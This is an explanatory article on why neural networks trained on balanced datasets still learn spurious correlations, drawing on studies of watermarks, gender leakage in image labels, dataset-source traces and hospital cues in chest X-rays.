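# Why a network can learn spurious correlations from a balanced training set

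## What a spurious correlation is and what balancing is meant to do

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that predicts the right answer but has no stable connection to it. Suppose most of the dog photographs in a collection come from an agency that prints a watermark on its pictures. A neural network trained to sort dogs from cats can then score well by detecting the watermark alone, but it will fail on dog photographs from other sources. Dataset curators try to prevent this by balancing, which means adjusting the collection until the watermark is equally common on dogs and cats. This usually stops the network from relying on the watermark, but networks trained on balanced collections still learn other spurious correlations. The reasons lie in what training rewards and what curators can count.

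### Classifiers, logits and kinds of task

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and assigns it to a class. A neural network does so by computing a raw score for each class, called a logit. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Engineers train the network on examples $x_i$ with known labels $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ measures the error on each example. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Training then adjusts the network $f$ to make the average loss small:

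$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation trains a network to lower its average loss on the training examples. This average does not show why an answer was right. Relying on a feature that helps on most examples and hurts on a few can lower the average loss, so training will tend to preserve that reliance.

In a two-class task, the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, since $p_{dog} = 1/(1+e^{-(z_{dog}-z_{cat})})$, so evidence for "dog" is also evidence against "cat". A multi-class task has more than two classes but only one correct label per input, and raising one logit lowers the probabilities of all the other classes. In a multi-label task, the network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for every label, so a picture can contain a dog and a cat, or neither.

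The format of the task affects what counts as relevant. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, discuss a photograph of an angler holding up a tench from ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes. ImageNet has a class for the fish but none for anglers or people, so the person counts as irrelevant. The person would be relevant to a multi-label classifier with a label for people, because a correct answer would include that label.

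### Core cues and spurious cues

A cue is any property of an input that a network could use to predict the label. A core cue is part of what the label means, such as an animal's shape when the network classifies animals. A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to the label.

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls an image feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it only tends to appear alongside the object, as fingers do in pictures of plasters. Singla and Feizi took 232 ImageNet classes, picked the five internal features of a network that contributed most to each class, and asked crowd workers whether each feature responded to the main object or to something else. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. These cues occurred naturally in ordinary photographs.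 Singla and Feizi chose the classes for their unusually high or low accuracy, so the share of spurious features may differ in the rest of ImageNet.

A second standard example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers often use for telling blond people from everyone else. Hair colour is the core cue. *DDB* (2025), a paper on balancing image data, points out that most of the blond people in CelebA are women with long hair, so gender and hair length both become spurious cues for blondness.

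### Three definitions, and the word "not"

Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a common cause. Machine learning papers rarely use this causal definition. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 of them and found it in 12. The most common idea, found in 126 papers, was that a spurious correlation fails to generalise beyond the training data. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) similarly call correlations spurious because they tend to change as real-world data shift. Another 104 papers defined spurious correlations by their relevance to the task, which depends mostly on what the researcher thinks the task is.

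A correlation can fail the causal test and still pass the generalisation test. Bell and Wang's example is the link between the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon drives both, so a statistician would call the link spurious. The link will still hold next month, though, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight could do reasonably well.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for a stricter definition in *Competency Problems*: in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature, such as one word, and the label is spurious. Under this definition, every label should be equally likely given any one feature. The word "amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but it also appears after negations and in sarcasm, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

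These definitions give very different results for a word like "not". In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences for the best-known datasets. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers often added a negation to produce a contradiction. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that in one such dataset, MultiNLI, 76.1% of pairs are contradictions when the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", compared with 30.0% when it contains none of them.

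Whether "not" is a spurious cue for contradiction depends on the definition. Under Gardner and colleagues' definition, it is spurious if its presence alone changes the odds of contradiction. Under the causal definition, it is hard to call it spurious. In an example from *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022), a statement that a differential compounds to a hefty sum is followed by the claim that it "will not grow", and removing "not" removes the contradiction. Under the generalisation test, the answer depends on how writers in the next dataset use negation.

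Joshi and colleagues try to distinguish these cases with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the cue would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to an example would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model has to use it but must not rely on it alone. They still call cues like "not" spurious, which stretches the word's usual meaning, but the distinction matters for balancing.

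Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that the causal definition and the single-feature definition do not imply each other. If reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts praise, even though swapping the dish would not change the sentiment. Conversely, if negation is equally common in good and bad reviews, it does not predict sentiment by itself, even though deleting it can reverse a review's sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that no definition of spuriousness means much without knowledge of the domain. Before curators can balance a cue, someone must therefore identify it and judge it spurious, which cannot be done from the data alone.

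A watermark is spurious under every one of these definitions. Adding one to a picture of a cat does not make the cat a dog, pictures from another source will lack it, and it is a single feature that predicts the label.

### A watermark on 2,000 photographs

Take a training set of 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats with the following counts.

| | Watermark | No watermark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
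| Cats | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The rule "watermark means dog, no watermark means cat" correctly labels 800 dogs and 800 cats, or 1,600 of 2,000 pictures, which is 80% accuracy without any information about the animal.

Each cell of the table is a group, meaning all examples that share one class and one value of a cue. The watermark rule classifies every picture correctly in two groups and incorrectly in the other two, dogs without a watermark and cats with one. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, so the rule's worst-group accuracy is zero.

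A network would learn this rule in training because it lowers the loss. A network with no information gives each class a probability of one half, for an average cross-entropy of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A network that responds only to the watermark does best by giving 80% to the class that the watermark favours, which lowers the average to about 0.50. Using the watermark is therefore an easy way to reduce the loss, unless the network already reads the animal's shape perfectly.

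Resampling the pictures so that half of each class carries the watermark gives 500 dogs with it and 500 without, and the same for cats. The watermark rule is then right on 500 dogs and 500 cats, which is half of the set and no better than chance. The best loss available from the watermark alone goes back to 0.69. Balancing is meant to ensure that using one particular cue on its own no longer lowers the loss.

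The original set was already balanced in one sense, since it had as many dogs as cats, but the watermark was still correlated with the class. The term "balanced" is therefore only clear if we specify which cue is balanced, meaning equally frequent in every class. Putting the watermark on half of the images in each class is convenient, but putting it on 30% of the dogs and 30% of the cats would also make it useless by itself for telling them apart.

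### Adding, removing and reweighting

A curator can reach that state by adding examples. Here, adding 600 dogs without a watermark and 600 cats with one would bring every group to 800 pictures. The second version of VQA, a well-known dataset of questions about images, uses this approach. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes how the dataset's makers added, for each question and picture, another picture for which the same question has a different answer.

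Adding examples reduces a spurious correlation only if the new examples come from a different process. Gardner and colleagues model a biased collector who starts from an even supply and rejects each example that goes against the bias with probability $r$. Among the examples kept that contain the cue, a fraction $1/(2-r)$ have the label the bias favours. For example, if the collector rejects three of every four watermarked cats but keeps every watermarked dog, 80% of the watermarked pictures will be dogs, whether the collection has a thousand pictures or a million.

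Removing examples takes less work. The curator cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, which here leaves 200 pictures per group and discards 1,200 of the 2,000. The curator must remove only enough examples to make the groups equal. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, where it becomes a new cue against contradiction.

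Reweighting keeps all the pictures and changes how much they count. If the training procedure draws each picture from the two small groups four times as often as each picture from the large ones, all four groups contribute equally on average. The drawback is that the network trains on the same 200 watermarked cats repeatedly and can memorise them. In a synthetic test by Idrissi and colleagues, reweighting worked only when they stopped training early, while removal worked without early stopping.

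Idrissi and colleagues also tried removal and reweighting on real benchmarks. On CelebA, with gender as the cue, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%. Reweighting the groups raised it to 84.3%, and removing examples raised it to 85.6%. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the cue, the gains were small, from 67.6% to 69.6% with reweighting and 68.9% with removal. Balancing a known cue helps, sometimes considerably, but every training example must be annotated for that cue.

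Balancing also works best on cues that have nothing to do with the label. Joshi and colleagues added two exclamation marks to some sentence pairs and, separately, grouped pairs by how many words the two sentences shared. They balanced the labels within each group, trained a language model on one group and tested it on the other. With the exclamation marks, it made little difference which group the model had trained on. But models trained on pairs with many shared words did poorly on pairs with few, even though shared words had not predicted the label in their training data. Word overlap, like "not", is part of how the sentences get their meaning, and balancing the labels is not enough for a model to learn how to use it.

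### Why the test set looks fine

People usually test a classifier's accuracy on data set aside before training. If a curator sets aside a random 400 of the original 2,000 photographs, about 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in that test set will carry the watermark, so the watermark rule will score about 80% there too. The test result therefore can't show whether a network recognises dogs or watermarks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) notes that validation and test data often share the spurious correlations of the training data, so accuracy drops only after the model goes into use.

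Gururangan and colleagues measured the effect on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. They trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, which should make the task impossible. It classified 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common class. The best model they tested with both sentences scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the pairs that the one-sentence classifier had got right, and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap may exist because the remaining pairs are harder, but cues shared by the training and test data clearly contributed a lot to the overall score.

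Worst-group accuracy would expose the watermark rule, provided the test pictures are labeled for the watermark. Those labels matter even when the training data are balanced. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the models trained on groups cut to equal size lost 10.4 points of worst-group accuracy. A test by group also covers only the groups that someone thought to define. If the curator balances the watermark in both the training and test pictures, every other cue from the same source can remain in both.

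One can also inspect single decisions with a saliency map, which shows each input pixel's estimated importance for one output of the network. Whichever check one uses, resampling the photographs ensures only that the watermark, taken alone, no longer predicts the animal.

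## Cues that nobody labelled

A watermark is easy to see and count, and in an experiment described below, balancing it stopped a network from relying on it. But annotations leave out most other features of a photograph, such as the lighting, the furniture, the camera used and how close the photographer stood. If one of these unlabelled cues predicts the label, a network can still learn it after a curator balances the watermark.

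Research has concentrated on labelled cues. In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) sorted 415 papers by the kind of bias they address. Among those about predictions that depend on some attribute, 246 dealt with known, labelled attributes, 8 with known but unlabelled attributes, and 30 with unknown attributes.

### How a cue survives balancing

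Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, a study of gender bias in image recognition. Suppose a dataset has as many pictures of men cooking as of women cooking. If children often appear in the cooking pictures, a network may learn to associate children with cooking. Children also appear with women more often than with men, so the network will too often label women as cooking.

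Some invented numbers show how this works.

| | Pictures | Pictures with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 500 | 200 |
| Men cooking | 500 | 100 |
| Women doing something else | 500 | 100 |
| Men doing something else | 500 | 50 |

Half of the cooks and half of the people doing something else are women, so knowing a person's gender does not help predict the activity. But children appear in 300 of the 1,000 cooking pictures and only 150 of the 1,000 others, so the rule "a child means cooking" is right on 1,150 of the 2,000 pictures, or 57.5%. A network that responds only to children can lower its average cross-entropy from 0.693 to 0.677, a small gain that training still rewards. The rule also labels 300 of the 1,000 women as cooking and only 150 of the 1,000 men, even though it doesn't use gender.

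The network learns to use children as a cue because their presence predicts cooking. Children also appear more often with women than with men, so the network's errors fall unevenly on the two groups. An unlabelled cue with no link to gender, such as the colour of the light in kitchens, would be just as useful, but comparing the network's errors on men and women would not reveal it.

A dataset can have balanced labels and still contain a misleading cue that nobody labelled. In *DPA*, a paper on measuring bias, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) imagine a dataset in which half of the cooks are women, but most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men do not. If nobody labelled the hairnets, a network could link them with both cooking and women. Several common bias measures would show no amplified bias here, because they start from how often gender and activity occur together in the training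 labels, and those counts are equal.

### Measuring how much the outputs reveal

Wang and colleagues therefore measured how well gender can be predicted from a network's answers. They trained a second network, which they call an attacker, to guess whether a picture shows a man or a woman without seeing the picture. The attacker received only the task labels, such as "plate" and "fork". Its accuracy on new examples is the dataset leakage:

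$$\lambda_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[f(Y_i) = g_i]$$

Here $Y_i$ is the set of correct labels for picture $i$, $g_i$ is the gender label, $f$ is the attacker, and the bracket is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. The attackers' data had equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy is 50%. Model leakage, $\lambda_M$, is the accuracy of another attacker that receives the trained network's outputs in place of the correct labels.

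A direct comparison of the two would be unfair, because the network makes mistakes and the correct labels contain none. Wang and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the network. They measured accuracy by F1, a score that combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the network finds. Bias amplification is the difference at equal F1, written $a$:

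$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

A positive value means that the network's outputs reveal more about gender than correct labels with the same number of random errors.

Wang and colleagues applied this to two collections, COCO and imSitu. COCO is a multi-label task in which the network names the objects in a picture. imSitu is a multi-class task in which it picks one activity, such as cooking or lifting. Neither task required the network to predict gender. To balance the data, they removed pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women. They could not balance COCO exactly, and the remaining ratio was at most 1.08 to 1.

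| | Training pictures | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Dataset leakage at equal F1 | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.72 | 70.46 | 60.53 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.15 | 63.22 | 52.85 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.26 | 76.93 | 56.46 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.99 | 74.83 | 53.20 | 21.63 | 33.94 |

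After balancing, the correct labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the networks' outputs still revealed it. Balancing did not reduce amplification in either collection. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because unlabelled features correlate with gender and cannot be balanced. COCO, for instance, has annotations for only 80 kinds of object.

### Other explanations of the result

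On COCO, balancing made the network's outputs less revealing even though amplification stayed the same, because amplification is the difference between two leakage figures and both fell. Model leakage dropped from 70.46% to 63.22%, which removes about a third of the excess over chance. On imSitu, it fell by only about two points.

Balancing also removed 73% of the COCO training pictures and 40% of the imSitu ones, and F1 dropped by 10.9 points on COCO and 6.2 on imSitu. A network that recognises objects poorly may rely more on their surroundings. Training on an unbalanced set of the same size would test this, but Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison. They did try a milder COCO split that allowed up to twice as many pictures of one gender as of the other for each object. It kept 15,473 pictures, and F1 fell by less than two points. Dataset leakage fell to 56.77%, most of the way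 to chance, but amplification was still 9.73. Loss of data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole COCO result. The milder imSitu splits don't provide a similar test, because their dataset leakage hardly changed.

The two attackers also received different kinds of input. One received the correct labels as yes-or-no values, and the other received the network's outputs as logits. A logit can contain a small amount of information about gender that never changes a decision. Some of the measured amplification, both before and after balancing, may therefore come from the use of logits.

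The estimates also depend on the attacker. Wang and colleagues tried seven attackers on the original COCO data and measured model leakage between 68.5% and 71.0%. They consider this stable, while Tokas and colleagues say such measures are highly sensitive to the attacker's settings. Given this 2.5-point spread, the small rises in amplification after balancing are too small to count as evidence of a real increase. Tokas and colleagues also object that the measure treats a rise in bias from 0 to 0.05 the same as a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, although a network that introduces bias into clean data is more worrying.

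Leakage does not identify the cue. Nobody labelled the children in the cooking pictures and checked whether the network responded to them, so their role as a cue remains a hypothesis. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that balancing the recorded labels leaves a good deal of gender information in the outputs. Even that balancing is hard. Tokas and colleagues used a balanced COCO subset with the same 3,078 men and 3,078 women, and report that only 12 objects could meet the requirement.

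### Removing gender cues with an adversary

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the gender information during training. They attached a critic to one of the network's internal layers. The critic is a small network that tries to predict gender from the layer's activations $h_i$. The main network $p$ then trains on a loss with two parts:

$$L_p = \sum_i \left[ L(p(X_i), Y_i) - \lambda L_c(c(h_i), g_i) \right]$$

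The first part of the main network's loss is the ordinary error on the task. The second is the critic's error with a minus sign, so the main network lowers its loss by increasing the critic's error. The weight of this second part is $\lambda$. Meanwhile, the critic keeps training to recover whatever gender information is left. This method is called adversarial training.

Training with the critic worked much better than balancing. With the critic on the last convolutional layer, amplification on the original COCO data fell from 9.93 to 4.57, while F1 fell only from 53.75 to 52.54. On imSitu, amplification fell from 20.47 to 6.63 and F1 from 40.11 to 37.85. Using the critic on the balanced sets reduced amplification further, to 2.51 on COCO and 4.64 on imSitu, but F1 was then 38.98 and 30.37 respectively.

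The method needs a gender label for every training picture, but no labels for children, hairnets or anything else correlated with gender, because the critic can detect any of them. It does not discourage the network from using spurious cues unrelated to gender, and it may remove useful information if a core cue is correlated with gender.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues blacked out the people in COCO images. Covering only the faces barely reduced amplification, from 9.93 to 9.29. Covering the whole rectangle around each person reduced it to 5.29, but F1 fell to 41.81 because the rectangles also hid objects. With the people hidden, gender could still be inferred from the outputs 64% of the time. The networks were trained on unbalanced data, so labelled objects account for part of that figure.

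### Gender cues across the whole picture

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) looked directly for the information that remains in the scene. They trained a network to predict the gender label itself, then retrained and tested it on versions of the pictures altered in various ways. They did this to find cues in the data, and they advise against using such classifiers in practice. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the classifier scores a random picture labelled "female" above a random picture labelled "male", so 50% is again chance.

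| What the classifier received (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The scene, with the person's silhouette blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of which labelled objects are present | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette alone, in white on black | 74.8% |
| The scene, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| A white rectangle showing the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| The average red, green and blue values of the picture | 58.0% |

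With the person completely covered, the classifier still did much better than chance. A classifier given only the average colour, as three numbers, scored 58.0%. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many of women are close-ups in which skin fills more of the frame. On OpenImages, another large collection, the scores were 63.1% with the person covered and 59.1% from the average colour alone.

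COCO has more pictures of men than of women, so Meister and colleagues repeated the tests with equal numbers. The result for covered people fell from 70.7% to 69.4%, and no result changed by more than two points. This shows that the cues don't come from the surplus of men. The check is weaker than it may seem, because AUC depends little on the size of the two classes, and equal numbers overall don't make each object equally common with men and women. Wang and colleagues balanced the objects but did not test which parts of the picture revealed gender.

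Meister and colleagues also used a version of Wang and colleagues' adversarial method that deletes pixels from the picture, and found that 76.8% of the deleted pixels lay in the background. They conclude that gender cannot be removed from such pictures without losing content that the task needs. But people fill less than a fifth of the average COCO picture, so the adversary probably deleted a larger share of the pixels showing people than of the background.

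These experiments show that the cues exist and that a network can learn them when gender is the target. A network trained for another task will not necessarily use them, as Meister and colleagues point out. Backgrounds can also predict a task's own label. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a network that classified pictures from a face dataset far better than chance, using only a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from the top left corner of each picture, where there was no face.

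### Recognising which dataset a picture came from

Every collection also has traces of how people gathered and processed it. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested for these traces with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on hand-designed image features to tell which of 12 widely used collections a picture came from, and it did much better than chance. They attributed this to differences in what the collections showed, how photographers had framed the objects, and photographic style.

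Networks could still tell later collections apart, although these were much larger and more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. After training on a million pictures from each, a modern network identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Even a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

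As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into three parts and trained networks to tell the parts apart. The networks could memorise small training sets, but they stayed at chance on new pictures. The real collections must therefore differ in some regular way. To test whether the difference lay in technical traces such as image compression, Liu and He blurred the pictures, shifted the colours or added noise, then retrained the network. Accuracy stayed at 75% or more after each change, and was still 68.4% with pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that technical traces were not the main cause.

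Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that conclusion. Their networks reached 84% to 87% on the same three collections, which confirms the basic finding. But the collections contain pictures of different sizes, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on the original size. Blurring or recolouring does not necessarily remove these traces.

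To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou gave the trained networks artificial textures with no objects in them. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp, where most pictures are small. They assigned 49% to 57% of the 640-by-640 textures to CC, where that size is more typical. The researchers then shrank every real picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224, so that the last resizing step was the same for all. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.

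Resolution clearly matters, but it may not explain all of the accuracy. After the extra resizing, accuracy was still twice the chance level, though Saleknia and Sabokrou note that this step does not remove all the traces. They argue that the three collections hardly differ in content, because sorting the pictures into three clusters by content matched the sources only 47% of the time. For this they used features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels to recognise content across changes in size and colour. Yet a simple classifier trained on the same features identified the source 66.9% of the time. A classifier can use information about the source in the features even when the pictures do not group mainly by source.

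The traces survive standard preparation and people mostly miss them, which matters more for balancing than what caused them. A curator can read resolution from the original files and balance it, but only if someone suspects that it is a cue.

Liu and He found that networks can pick up these traces without being trained to find them. They froze a network trained on ImageNet without labels, then trained only a final layer to identify the source, which it did with 76.2% accuracy. A network trained for an unrelated purpose can therefore already contain features that separate the sources, and if one source has more examples of some class, those features will help predict that class.

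### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

The source of a medical image can predict its label. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as one hospital. Diseases are much more common in some collections than in others. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.82% of the images in MIMIC and 1.31% of those in NIH, both American collections. When researchers pool the two, an image's source predicts pneumonia even though it is not a feature of the patient's lungs.

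Compton and colleagues trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital. They tested both networks on images from the two hospitals and recorded worst-group accuracy over four groups, the sick and healthy patients of each hospital. They repeated this for nine labels and every ordered pair of hospitals, for a total of 108 settings. In 47 settings (43%), adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy, even though it made the training data more like the test data.

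The pattern of errors suggests that the networks were using the hospital as a cue. A network that uses this cue should do better on sick patients from the hospital where the disease is common and on healthy patients from the other hospital, and worse on everyone else. Both changes occurred in 37 of the 47 harmful settings. This comes closer to showing that networks use the cue than the leakage experiments do, because it shows the cue changing answers on the task itself.

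Compton and colleagues then balanced the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the disease was equally common in both. Balancing did better than pooling alone in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had been harmful, and in 33 of those 45 it also beat training on one hospital. But it made things worse in 26 of the 61 settings where pooling had not been harmful. Much of that damage probably came from discarding data. When Compton and colleagues held the training set size fixed, worst-group accuracy fell in 16% of tasks instead of 27%. Balancing helped most when the two hospitals had very different rates of disease.

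Images still carry traces of the hospital they came from after the training set is balanced. Compton and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of networks trained to detect disease. It identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals the network had never seen in training, although the same activations gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on the disease. A network trained on a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels identified which of four hospitals an image came from 73% of the time. From the same patch, a network could separate one pair of hospitals from the other pair with 99.6% accuracy.

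More recent work confirms that these traces are hard to remove. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 images from each of the same four collections, converted them to one file format and size, cropped them to the lungs, and covered the top corners, where hospitals often place markers. A network still identified the source with 99.28% accuracy. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports near-perfect results on the four collections.

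Dack and Dai then replaced the X-rays with line drawings of the organs' outlines, and accuracy was still about 89%. They suggest that the shapes may reflect differences between the patient populations. Alternatively, the software that traced the outlines may have behaved differently on images from different machines. In either case, removing every visible marker would not have hidden the source of the images.

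Balancing the hospitals does not always make these traces useless for predicting the disease. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that two things can be independent overall and still depend on each other once the image is known. Suppose that either a disease or an old scanner can make an X-ray hazy. In a balanced set, knowing only the hospital does not help predict the disease. But if an image is hazy, knowing that it came from the hospital with the old scanner makes disease less likely, so traces of the hospital still help the network. This problem arises when the hospital cannot be identified perfectly from the image. In line with this, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the hospital could be identified from the activations of networks trained on that label 93% of the time, compared with 99% for other labels. Schrouff, Bellot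 and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that in many cases balancing does not selectively remove the unwanted dependency, and that it can interfere with other remedies.

Equalizing disease rates between hospitals also does not remove differences within each hospital. Compton and colleagues note that hospitals may send certain kinds of patients to certain scanners or departments. If both hospitals send their sickest patients to a portable scanner, the traces it leaves in the images will predict disease in the pooled data. A curator whose records name the hospital but not the scanner cannot balance the data by scanner.

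## Why balancing each cue separately is not enough

Labelling every cue would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a curator knows which dog and cat photographs carry a watermark and which show an indoor scene, and balances both cues:

| | Watermark, indoors | Watermark, outdoors | No watermark, indoors | No watermark, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Cats | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 |

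Half of the dogs and half of the cats have a watermark, and half of each are indoors, so neither cue alone helps to tell them apart. But the curator has not balanced the combination of the two cues. The rule "a watermark indoors or no watermark outdoors means dog, anything else means cat" is right on 1,600 of the 2,000 pictures, the same 80% that the watermark rule reached before balancing.

Making all eight groups the same size would fix the imbalance in this table. With more cues, this approach quickly requires too much data, and in some tasks balancing combinations would also remove what the network is supposed to learn.

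### The condition for single cues

The strictest version of balancing cue by cue follows from the single-feature definition of Gardner and colleagues. For any word $x_i$ and any label $y$ from the set of labels $Y$, it requires:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

With three labels, as in natural language inference, each label should have a probability of one third given any single word. They argue that ordinary data collection nearly always violates this condition, because people have habits and blind spots about many words. In their model of a biased collector, rejecting one in ten of the examples that go against the bias raises the favoured label's share from 50% to 52.6%.

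More data from the same collector makes such a bias easier to detect. If a word has no bias and appears $n$ times, the share of one of two labels varies around one half with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. A word therefore counts as biased if its share exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z$ sets how strict the test is. Testing 10,000 words at once, with at most a 1% chance of any false alarm, requires a $z$ of about 4.75. A word that appears 100 times must then reach 74%, while one that appears 10,000 times needs only 52.4%. The mild bias above would show up only in common words.

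When Gardner and colleagues ran a three-label version of this test on the 28,000 words in SNLI, they found far more biased words than earlier studies, which had looked for the most extreme correlations. "For" and "to" appeared slightly too often with the neutral label, and "there" and "near" with entailment. To see whether such words affect a trained model, they gave it a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. On average, the model gave entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 least linked. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

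### Imbalance by chance

Cues also become imbalanced when nobody has any bias at all. Imagine 10,000 cues that have nothing to do with the label, each occurring in 100 images drawn from a population that is half dogs and half cats. For any one cue, the number of dogs among its 100 images follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The probability that dogs make up less than 40% or more than 60% of those images is

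$$P(X < 40) + P(X > 60) \approx 0.035$$

so we should expect about 350 of the 10,000 cues to fall outside that range. If the cues overlap, the count will vary more from one collection to the next, but its average stays the same.

More data reduces these chance imbalances, although it would not correct a bias in how the images were collected. If each cue occurred in 400 images instead of 100, the standard deviation of the share showing dogs would halve to 2.5 percentage points, and we would expect fewer than one of the 10,000 cues to fall outside 40–60%. But a larger collection also contains more rare cues, and some of those will occur in only 100 images.

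Chance imbalances don't usually recur in a separate test set, so a network that relies on them has lower test accuracy. This makes the problem easier to notice than reliance on a watermark that appears throughout the data source. How much a network relies on weak cues like chance imbalances depends on the training process, which also favours cues that are easy to learn.

### Combinations that carry the label

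Even data that met the single-word condition exactly could contain misleading combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with a training set of four phrases for classifying sentiment:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can get all four phrases right either by learning that "not" reverses the adjective and "very" does not, or by memorising the phrases. A model that has memorised them will call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". It will have to guess on "good" by itself, which contains none of the memorised phrases.

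The obvious next step is to balance word pairs too. Schwartz and Stanovsky test this idea on the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

| Inputs | Original label | Label of the added example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original four examples, each input is balanced separately, but a model can still learn the function from the two inputs together. Balancing the pairs means adding each pair again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. The four phrases have the same structure, with "not" and "bad" as the 1s and negative sentiment as the output 1. Balancing their word pairs would require labeling "very good" negative as often as positive.

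If the longest document has $n$ words and a curator balances every combination of up to $n$ words, every complete document is equally likely to have each label, so no model could do better than chance.

This proves that balancing single words can leave pairs of words that a model can exploit, and that balancing every combination leaves no signal, but it does not prove that every level of balancing in between fails. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a "sweet spot" with no spurious correlations and enough signal to learn from, and whether any balancing algorithm could find it.

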